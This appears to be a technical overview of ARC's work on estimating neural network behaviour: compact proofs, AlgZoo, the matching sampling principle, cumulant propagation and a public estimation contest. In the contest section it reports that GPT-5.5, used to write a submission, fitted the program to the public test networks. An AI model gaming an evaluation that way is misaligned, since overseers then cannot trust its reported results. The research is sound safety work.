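Formal proofs can be used to grade explanations with less reliance on judgement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs that the networks are at least a certain percentage accurate. An explanation is better if it gives a shorter proof, a higher percentage, or both. ARC funded the project.

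The networks were one-layer transformers, which compute how much weight, or attention, to give each item in a sequence. Each one took four numbers from 0 to 63 and was trained to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could also check every one.

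They studied one network in detail and confirmed that the others worked the same way. The network gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to. Each proof consists of a theorem that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any such network, together with a record of running that program on the network's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so the number of arithmetic operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length.

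| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| consider only pairs of numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| the same, without an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on how attention averages its inputs. For example, the network is right on the sequence 5, 17, 42, 9 if it is right on all the related sequences that keep 42 as the largest number and 9 as the last, but use at most one other number from the original. This leaves around 64³ combinations to check instead of 64⁴. By also reusing intermediate results, Gross and colleagues made the proof about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one and lost less than five percentage points.

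Shortening the proof further loses much more accuracy. To avoid checking all combinations of three numbers, a proof has to bound parts of the network separately, assuming the worst about each. The averaging trick reduces this loss. Suppose one part contributes 10y and another contributes −10y plus a tiny amount, where y is 0 or 1. Their sum is always close to 0, but their separate minimums are 0 and about −10, so the bound is about −10. If we first move the average of the second part into the first, the large terms cancel and the bound is close to 0. The trick doubles the accuracy proved, with a proof of about the same length.

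Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. Shorter proofs generally used more knowledge of the network and gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. That relationship was clearest for one group of strategies, where it explained about 41% of the variation.

### Errors with no structure

In these transformers, the rule for how much attention each number gets is a 64 × 64 matrix in which one simple pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. A short proof would keep that pattern and bound the rest. But the matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them out takes time. Gross and colleagues instead simplified each factor separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than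 the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

If 100 errors are each 1 or −1, their sum could be as large as 100 if they all have the same sign, but it is typically about 10 if the signs are independent. A worst-case bound has to allow for 100, and this kind of overestimate can multiply when errors pass through several layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why random errors don't build up, and they suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees.

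ARC already expected proofs about large networks to be out of reach. It compares the problem to proving that the digits of π are evenly distributed, which seems to be true because nothing makes them uneven. Researchers who study networks already assume a lack of structure informally. If they find a curve-detecting unit that feeds into a later curve detector, they don't first prove that no other unit cancels the first one's effect.

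Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the same transformers that roughly follows the second strategy in the table but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But the estimates give less assurance because, unlike proven lower bounds, they can be too high.

Later researchers have used compact proofs mainly to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks trained to combine elements of a group, such as two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier papers had explained how these networks work in conflicting ways, and the new explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for checking the accuracy and simplicity of explanations. But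 people still write the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the key bottleneck for larger models.

Explanations can also be hard to rank when one gives a shorter proof and the other a tighter bound. Surprise accounting avoids this by measuring both length and tightness in bits, but someone has to decide how to count the bits.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). ARC published them as a challenge for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. ARC judges the estimate either by its error for a given amount of computation, as it would judge sampling, or by surprise accounting.

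ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. After reading each number, the network takes weighted sums of that number and its old hidden values, then applies a ReLU to get the new hidden values.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | fully understood |
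| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not understood well enough to estimate the accuracy |

The smallest network has to find the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC showed that the difference between the network's scores for the two positions always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network's accuracy depends only on which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal for the network to be accurate, and they are, to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

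The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four easy regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks it plausible that training applied about as much optimization, so it considers the network fully understood. ARC also used the analysis to write down weights, all 1 or −1, that always give the right answer.

This approach amounts to checking the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the sequence's length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries among the weights. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, although it built an improved version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

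The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden values, too many for this method, so ARC looked for values with a recognizable meaning. Two of them together track the largest number so far. If the inputs are 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 and then 2.0, one value is about 1.2, the maximum before the last input, and the other is about 0.8, the amount by which the last input raised it. Three more values follow from these, and two of them involve the maximum with one recent input left out. This helps with the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC built a network with 22 hidden values by hand on this principle, and it reached 99% accuracy.

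But this doesn't explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 hidden values depend on many others at once, and ARC could not match most of the 16 hidden values to values in the hand-built version. ARC also ignored the errors in its approximations, which grow as the values become more complicated. So ARC could describe part of what the network does, but could not use that description to adequately estimate the network's accuracy.

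ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and said that success would be a major breakthrough. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC proposed adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error across the altered networks. It expects a solution to combine recognizable features with the symmetry methods, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand.

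Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC regards understanding AlgZoo's small networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large one. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. For example, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports sample-free estimates that beat sampling for very wide networks whose weights are random and untrained.

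## Matching random sampling: the current test and its results

The result on wide random networks came after ARC changed its goal. ARC previously had no benchmark for judging its estimators. In 2025, it adopted random sampling as the standard. A mechanistic estimator passes if it is as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

ARC imagines using such an estimator to make catastrophic AI outputs less likely. A program called a catastrophe detector would label each output catastrophic (1) or not (0). One process would search for inputs on which catastrophes are likely, and another would train the system to make them less likely on those inputs. Both processes require estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, and sampling is very slow when that probability is small.

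### The matching sampling principle

Let M_θ be a function with architecture M and parameters θ, such as a neural network with weights θ. Averaging its output over 1/ε² random inputs x gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle says that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, such that for every ε > 0:

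1. The length of π is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.
2. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run M_θ on 1/ε² inputs.
3. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
4. G is mechanistic.

The order of the quantifiers means that one estimator has to work for every θ, so anything specific to a particular network has to come from π. The same π also has to work for every ε, so a user who wants more accuracy needs more computation but not a new explanation.

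ARC limits the length of π partly because it wants to learn π alongside θ with a similar amount of compute. It also argues that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have much more structure than could fit in a description as long as the object itself.

This first version fails because π can just be the answer. If M_θ has an average output of 0.49, π can be the number 0.49, and G can copy it. That meets the first three conditions, and nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely enough for the fourth to rule it out.

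ARC's repair is to ask many questions about the same function. M_θ now takes a second input c, called the context, and G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. For example, c could be a question to a language model and x the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. The third condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

Since π can't depend on c, it would have to contain an answer for every possible context. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10^30 contexts, far too many to list. The repair depends on having many contexts, because a table of all eight answers for a three-bit c would still fit in π.

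The condition averages over c because requiring accuracy for every c would be too demanding. The context c could be a computer program that M_θ runs on x, and G would then have to estimate the average output of any program without an explanation of how it works.

### Explanations built during training

The principle says that a good explanation exists but not that anyone can find it. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm uses a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the choice of training data, to produce parameters θ(s). The principle then says that there is an explaining algorithm that uses the same seed to produce an explanation π(s), in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The accuracy condition now averages over both c and s:

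E_{c,s}[(G(θ(s), π(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(s)(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_θ(s)(c, x)]].

The explaining algorithm is meant to run alongside training and record structure as it forms. If explaining takes as much computation as training, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The previous version is the special case where both algorithms have unlimited computation, so training can find the worst possible θ and the explaining algorithm can find the best possible π.

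An explanation π may include facts that G can't check. Suppose training tries many random settings of θ and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explainer can detect this during training and state it in π, but G has to accept the statement without verification. That is reasonable when the developer runs both algorithms, but less so when π comes from someone trying to win an argument.

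A further version drops ε. Let M′ be the function that runs M on m separate inputs and returns the average. M′ takes m times as long as M, and its output has 1/m of the variance. So an estimator that matches a single run of M′ also matches m runs of M, which is the original condition with ε² = 1/m. The two versions are almost equivalent, but ARC notes that the same estimator must work for every m.

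In the same trick, M′ can contain a cleverer sampling method instead of a plain average, and matching one run of M′ then means matching that method. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* makes the stronger conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure, provided the estimator has the history of how training or selection produced the parameters. This would imply, for example, that a program could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

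ARC also considers the case where M is a general-purpose interpreter, which treats θ as a program and runs it for at most a million steps. A single estimator for this M would solve the problem for every architecture, because the interpreter can run any of them. In a case ARC calls "arguably bold", the program is the context c instead of θ, so there is no explanation and G would have to search for the program's structure itself.

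### Why only match sampling?

If structure is so useful, it may seem odd to ask only for a match. The reason is that some of a function's behaviour has no structure. Take the earlier function of 100 bits in which only the first 10 bits matter, and suppose its outputs on the 1,024 settings of those bits behave like coin flips. With this explanation, G can check as many settings as time allows and assume that half of the rest give 1. The typical errors are:

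| Runs of the function | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |

The mechanistic estimate is always better than sampling, but with 512 runs its error is smaller by only a factor of two. ARC expects many functions to have a range like this, where the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling, so a general theorem can't guarantee more than matching sampling.

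ARC expects to do much better than random sampling on functions with a lot of structure, as in the earlier example where the independence of three conditions cut the samples needed from 10¹⁸ to about three million. It hopes the same is true of trained networks, but the principle doesn't imply this. The principle would still be true if the estimator only ever matched sampling on trained networks.

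### Intersections of random half-spaces

ARC began with a geometric problem. Given k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n-dimensional space, what is the probability that another random direction x is within 90 degrees of all of them, meaning that the dot products v₁·x, …, v_k·x are all at least 0? Each dot product is at least 0 for half of all directions x, so the presumption of independence gives 2^(−k). The same calculation gives the probability that every unit in a one-layer ReLU network outputs 0.

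The vectors v₁, …, v_k are the context. There are no parameters θ, so there is no explanation π either.

Let h_t(x) be 1 if v_t·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The answer is the average of the product h₁h₂…h_k, which the estimator builds up one factor at a time:

1. Start with the constant polynomial 1.
2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next h_t.
3. Replace the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, measured by average squared error.
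4. After the last factor, return the exact average of the polynomial.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which n^d ≤ 1/ε², so a larger budget allows a more detailed polynomial.

An example with two half-spaces and d = 1 shows how this works. Only the direction of x matters, so we can let x be a list of standard normal draws. The closest linear function to h₁ is 1/2 + 0.399(v₁·x). Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives 1/4 + 0.159(v₁·v₂). In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 or −0.1. If it is 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592 and the exact probability is 0.26594. Treating h₁ and h₂ as independent gives 0.25, and an estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.044.

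Finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. ARC avoided this by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other when their input is normally distributed. This reduces the running time to at most a constant multiple of k(log 1/ε)²/ε², compared with kn/ε² for sampling. Ignoring constants, the method is slower than sampling only when 1/ε is greater than 2^√n, which for n = 100 means more than a million samples.

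ARC also believes it has solved a case where the v's are somewhat more likely to point in one direction. It has no general solution when they come from an arbitrary normal distribution, or when a learning algorithm has chosen them.

### Satisfiability and permanents

Also in 2025, ARC extended this approach to other averages of products, where M(c, x) = F(c₁, x)F(c₂, x)…F(c_k, x) and c₁, …, c_k are random. In random 3-SAT, each c_i is a three-variable clause like those in Neyman's random formulas, and F(c_i, x) is 1 if x satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise. The average of the product is then the fraction of inputs that satisfy every clause. For the permanent of an n × n matrix, each c_i is a row, and x randomly assigns each row a different column. F(c_i, x) is the row's entry in its assigned column, so the permanent is n! times the average of the product.

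As before, the estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies after each step. Let g be the product so far and f the product of the remaining factors. The final answer depends only on the average of fg, so the estimator can drop any part of g that f is unlikely to interact with. This requires only the distribution that f comes from, not f itself. ARC uses linear algebra to rank the parts of g by how strongly a typical f interacts with them, and keeps the highest-ranked parts.

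Random 3-SAT with 100 variables shows why this works. If each variable is written as 1 or −1, any function of the variables is a weighted sum of patterns, where each pattern is the product of a set of variables. The squared weights of all the patterns in f add up to at most 1. There are 161,700 sets of three variables, and by symmetry each has the same expected squared weight, which is therefore at most 1/161,700. Individual patterns in larger sets, up to 50 variables, matter even less, and ignoring them reduces accuracy only slightly.

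ARC reports that its methods match or beat sampling on half-spaces and random 3-SAT, ignoring logarithmic factors. A second method for 3-SAT also covers other products in which the patterns have arbitrary sizes but random signs. On permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s, ARC's method is further behind sampling. ARC published these results as working notes in May 2026 and called the post an interim update.

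Random problems can also make sampling too easy to beat. In 2025, ARC listed permanents of random matrices with entries 1 and −1 among the problems it had solved, but in 2026 it called that case trivial. The permanent of such a matrix is a sum of n! products, each 1 or −1. Any two of them are uncorrelated, so their average is typically about 1/√(n!) in size. An estimator that always outputs 0 is therefore about as accurate as a sampler that averages n! randomly chosen products, or 3,628,800 products for a 10 × 10 matrix. So matching sampling on random instances doesn't by itself show that an estimator makes much use of structure.

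### Wide random networks

The most developed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The networks have L hidden layers, with n units in every layer, including the input and output. The inputs are standard normal draws, and the weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common initialization for ReLU networks.

The estimator uses the weights of one particular network to approximate the average of each output over random inputs. Much of the existing theory of wide networks averages over random weights instead. That average is 0 here by symmetry, because reversing the signs of the last layer's weights reverses the output. It therefore gives no information about an individual network.

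The estimator uses cumulant propagation with all cumulants up to some order K. The original rules cover only sums and products, so it replaces ReLU with a polynomial approximation, again made from Hermite polynomials.

A direct version of this doesn't work well. The formula for the covariance of two units after a ReLU is a series in powers of their covariance before the ReLU. For two different units in a network 256 wide, that covariance is about 1/16, so its powers shrink quickly (1/16, 1/256, 1/4,096) and the estimator can stop after a few terms. But the variance of a single unit is about 1, so its powers don't shrink. ARC's researchers therefore used a separate method for cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. When K is odd, they also tracked one extra number that summarizes the cumulants of the next order. When they removed these two changes, the error stopped falling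 as the networks got wider.

A second improvement makes the estimator about n times faster without changing its answer. A full table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, about 17 million for n = 256. The researchers showed that the estimator can store the same information in a number of entries proportional to n² and compute with those entries directly.

They proved the following about expected squared error and running time, leaving out constant factors:

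| Method | Squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | ε² | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | ε² | n²/ε² |
| Cumulant propagation with compressed tables | ε² | n/ε² |

The last row requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². For both versions, the theorems keep the depth fixed as the width grows and average the error over the random weights. They also assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers believe more work would remove this restriction.

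They tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and with 2 to 12 hidden layers, setting K between 1 and 4. The true averages came from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the compressed versions compared with sampling as follows, for the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
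| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard method that spreads sample points more evenly, made sampling only 1 to 10 times better. In networks with four hidden layers, the squared error of cumulant propagation fell roughly as 1/n^K at large widths n, so doubling the width with K = 3 cut it by a factor of about eight. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse.

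Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. In one test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average is a probability. They used K = 3, which took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing 0 for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it was more accurate than all the alternatives they tried until the probability was almost 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,700.

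### Where sampling still wins

Depth is the main weakness. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* conjectures that the squared error is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends on K. For any fixed depth, this bound is small if the network is wide enough. But nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

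Sampling is also often faster in actual running time. ARC counted arithmetic operations and did not seriously try to make its code fast. The researchers expect better code to fix this.

The estimates can also replace sampled estimates in training, because they vary smoothly with the weights. The researchers used them to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, both with four hidden layers. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the accuracy guarantee applies only to random weights, and the weights stop being random once training starts.

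### A trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights uses the two-layer network for which it does not expect cumulant propagation to work. The network has one very wide hidden layer of n₁ units and a single output. The first layer's weights are random, but the second layer's may be trained or even chosen by an adversary.

ARC instead approximates the network, up to its last activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation π supplies the polynomial's coefficients, which determine the cumulants of the network's output before that last function, and these determine the average output. The coefficients fit within the length limit as long as the sampling budget to be matched is below n₁ runs, and ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn them during training.

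The hard step is computing the cumulants from the coefficients. The variance is a scaled sum of squared coefficients, but each higher cumulant is an infinite sum over ways of combining tables of coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the number of inputs, a program has time to approximate this sum by brute force. For a hidden layer that is large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for a faster method in 2025. It also warned that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it would be slower than sampling in practice.

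### A public contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on cumulant propagation. Entrants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average value of each unit. The score is the mean squared error on the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget the program used, so lower is better. That fraction has a minimum, which stops inaccurate programs from winning by using very little compute. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

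The first main phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and allowed enough computation to run each network about 65,000 times. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), unofficially surveyed the published write-ups with the help of a language model. The errors below are for public test networks, and the methods used different amounts of computation.

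| Method | Squared error on last layer |
|---|---|
| AIcrowd's sampling reference | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 66,048 fixed directions | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| An improved form of cumulant propagation | 27 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Leading entry on the public board, method unpublished | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The figure for fixed directions comes from *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026). Several teams built the same set of inputs, which consists of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. Any two directions from different groups have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16. The inputs are spread very evenly rather than chosen independently at random, but the program still runs the network on them and treats the results as typical, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

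One participant used a computer-checked bound for an infinitely wide network to argue that no other fixed set of inputs of the same size can do noticeably better if every input has a non-negative weight. The leading entry's error is about five times lower, so jamesrahenry suspects that it adapts to each network's weights.

Team Puffi developed the improved form of cumulant propagation, which cut the squared error by 77% compared with K = 3 and by 48% compared with K = 4, using a small fraction of the computation K = 4 needs. Its error on the same networks was still about eight times that of the fixed directions. The team had more success combining the two approaches. It calculated the averages after layer 9 from cumulants, compared them with the averages from its chosen inputs, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This reduced the squared error by about 18%.

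To test how much their program could improve, another participant replaced its means and covariances at every layer with almost exact values. The final squared error was still 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, higher than the sampling reference, although the program used much less computation. Better estimates of means and covariances alone would therefore not have beaten sampling at the full budget.

The analytic method does better relative to sampling as networks get wider, as ARC's theory predicts. jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling limited to about twice as many runs as the network's width. At width 64, sampling was already ahead at a depth of 24 layers. At width 1,024, the analytic method stayed ahead to a depth of at least about 48 layers. The two were roughly equal at the contest's width of 256 and depth of 32, but sampling used only about 512 runs in that comparison, and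 the contest allowed 65,000. The extra runs cut sampling's squared error by a factor of more than 100, while the analytic method can't use the extra computation unless it tracks more cumulants.

The contest also showed how automated scoring can fail. The two best public scores disappeared in a final rescore, and no published method could explain them. Another entrant disclosed that, because of a bug, the operation counter had missed half the arithmetic in one kind of multiplication, which let their best-scoring program draw roughly twice as many samples. A third reported that GPT-5.5, which they had used to write their program, had fitted it to the public test networks, a problem that a second language model caught.

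For the second phase, AIcrowd switched to networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. It also banned all computation outside its counting software. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The final ranking depends on a private run on new networks. A participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd has apparently not published final results for either phase, so it's unclear whether the wider networks changed the outcome.

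### The distance to an ordinary trained network

The second-phase networks have 16.8 million weights, but they are untrained and so have no learned structure. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The missing inductive step is a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. In a trained network, a few high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the explanation would have to identify them.

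One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. For example, if training has made many rows of weights nearly identical, the distribution could specify one shared row plus small random differences. This description compresses the weights, and ARC hopes that a method that works for random weights would also work for the randomness that remains.

ARC no longer thinks this works exactly as it first stated. A network could scramble its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, then use only the result. In that case, the explanation may need to compress the scrambled result instead of the weights.

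Ordinary networks differ from ARC's in other ways too. The theorems assume inputs from a normal distribution, whereas a language model's inputs are text, whose distribution nobody has a formula for. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* lists such inputs as a key open challenge. ARC has also not solved random transformers or random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. It expects recurrent networks to be much harder because repeated weights let a network carry out any computation, and it thinks solving them could be major progress toward the full principle.

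As of 12 November 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not announced a solution for trained networks on its blog, where the newest post was an overview of how its agenda had developed. The largest fully trained network for which ARC has reported a mechanistic estimate about as efficient as sampling is still AlgZoo's 32-parameter network.

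## Does every striking pattern have a short checkable reason?

Work on trained networks could be stuck because nobody has found the right explanations yet, or because no explanations are short enough to use. The second possibility would limit any method that judges claims only by the arguments given for them. If a claim is true but nobody could give an argument for it, neither the proof checker V nor a heuristic estimator G that relies on arguments can accept it.

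### Soundness when arguments can be overturned

Christiano and colleagues ask what would follow if, beyond some point, p + 2 were composite for every prime p that mathematicians checked. After enough cases, mathematicians should stop expecting more twin primes, despite the heuristic argument. But must there also be some structure in the primes that explains the change and would have altered G's estimate if someone had pointed it out?

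Their paper turns this into a requirement called heuristic soundness. Imagine that one team submits any arguments it likes against a statement φ, and a second team then replies. The statement is heuristically plausible if there is some fixed probability above 0 that the second team can always get back to. In symbols, where Π is what the first team submits and Π′ adds the reply,

inf_Π sup_{Π′ ⊇ Π} G(φ | Π′) > 0.

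G is sound if every true statement is plausible. For example, the counting argument gives "Fermat's equation has no solution with exponent 3" a probability of 0, but the algebraic argument raises it to 1.

Soundness is a strong requirement for statements about all numbers. Suppose some property holds for every n, but the best available argument gives each n an independent 99.9% chance of having it. By that estimate, the chance that the first 10,000 numbers all have it is about 0.005%, and the chance that every number does is 0. So a sound G needs an argument that the chance of failure shrinks quickly as n grows. Proving that G is sound would require showing that no such statement is true by coincidence, and Christiano and colleagues know of no technique that could show this for even one statement.

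G could also be sound in several uninteresting ways. It could never give a statement a probability of 0 without a disproof. It could always follow the longest argument, so that the second team wins every time. It could treat checked cases as evidence, and supporters of a true statement about all numbers can always list more of them. Or it could permanently reserve some probability for undiscovered structure, whether or not any exists. We therefore learn little from an estimator's soundness unless the estimator is deductive and has the other properties that Christiano and colleagues want.

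They also suggest how far above 0 the probability should be. Some numbers have binary digits that no program can predict better than by guessing, so a true statement that lists the first k digits deserves a probability of only about 2^(−k). Supporters of a true statement that takes k bits to write down should therefore be able to raise its probability back above ε2^(−k), for some small constant ε. If G is well calibrated, the expected number of true statements that fail this test is at most ε.

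### Truths that G cannot settle

The matching requirement, completeness, is that for every true statement, some set of arguments brings G's estimate as close to 1 as we like and keeps it there, whatever arguments are added later. No estimator can meet this requirement. Let D be the statement "no arguments can make G's estimate of D settle at 1". If D is true, it is a true statement for which G's estimate can't settle at 1. If D is false, some arguments make G's estimate of D settle at 1, so its estimate of the true statement "D is false" settles at 0.

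(The 2022 paper makes the same claim about a weaker form of completeness, in which supporters only need to be able to bring the estimate back to 1 after each attack. Its short argument seems to need a further assumption, because an estimator that sides with the longest argument meets this weaker form.)

Christiano and colleagues know of no similar obstacle to soundness. G can avoid the known paradoxes if it assigns some probability to being unsound, or if its estimates of some self-referential statements keep going up and down as it receives more arguments.

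Statements about consistency are a harder case. ZFC is the standard list of axioms for mathematics, and Gödel showed that it can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. But a simple heuristic argument suggests that it is inconsistent. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly does. So if ZFC is consistent, a sound G needs to be given an argument that answers this one.

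Christiano and colleagues consider two:

- Most of ZFC's axioms describe ways to build new sets from old ones. If we start from the empty set and build for long enough, we get a collection in which all the axioms hold, so they can't contradict each other. But ZFC can't prove that the process ever gets that far, and nobody knows what G should estimate about it.
- ZFC can prove that any finite part of its list of axioms is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite part. If G treats the existence of an argument as a reason for belief, it could conclude that every finite part is almost certainly consistent. Then so is the whole list, because a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms.

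The second reply requires G to rely on its own conclusions. Löb's theorem shows that an ordinary proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement. This limit may not apply to G, because its conclusions remain open to revision, but Christiano and colleagues think it is too early to tell.

### Chebyshev's bias

In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than they leave remainder 1. Up to 100, 13 primes leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. Up to 10,000, the counts are 619 and 609. Remainder 1 is occasionally more common, but remainder 3 is ahead for the great majority of limits, by a suitable measure. A simple heuristic argument would give the two remainders equal shares.

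This happens because the even split applies to a count that includes powers of primes, in which the square of a prime counts half as much as a prime. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, as 9, 25 and 49 do, so these squares add only to the count for remainder 1. For the two counts to balance, more of the primes themselves must leave remainder 3. There are 24 squares of odd primes up to 10,000, so remainder 3 should lead by about 12 among the primes, and it leads by 10.

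Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians took many decades to recognize this argument. There is still no full proof. In the Alignment Research Center's February 2025 post *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman notes that the known proof assumes forms of the Riemann Hypothesis stronger than the original.

If a sound deductive estimator exists, a heuristic argument should explain every regularity of this kind. Christiano and colleagues think the record supports this. They judge that mathematicians have adequately explained a significant majority of the well-studied regularities, and that a thorough investigation of an unexplained one would probably succeed within months or years. They give no count, and their only standard for an adequate explanation is that mathematicians find it convincing. They also say consistency statements may be an exception.

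### The no-coincidence principle

ARC quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's general principle that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, a million random digits would contain about 100,000 threes, give or take about 300. If the first million digits of π contained 110,000 threes, Gowers would expect a reason, though not necessarily a proof.

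Gowers's principle implies only that the excess of threes has a reason, and that reason might apply only to the early digits. Someone reasoning by ordinary induction would instead expect threes to stay unusually common in the later digits.

To apply the principle to a circuit, we also need to limit the length of the reason. A circuit has finitely many inputs, so a list of all its outputs is always a valid argument, and soundness is trivial. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues proposed that the length of a reply, plus any surprise that remains in the claim after it, should be at most the combined length of the claim and the counterarguments, up to a constant. They were not sure this was the right formula. The formula also depends on G, which nobody has written down.

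ARC formulated a version without G in 2023 and published it in Neyman's post. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate is a one-to-one function. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, so it rearranges the 2^(3n) possible strings. Call a circuit zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. When n = 1, this means 000, 010, 100 and 110 all give outputs ending in 1. A random rearrangement of the eight strings has this property with probability 1/70.

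The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a fast program W (ARC calls it V) that reads a reversible circuit C and a certificate π, such that:

1. For every zero-avoiding circuit C, W accepts some π whose length is at most a fixed power of the size of C.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, W accepts no π at all.

### How unlikely the property is

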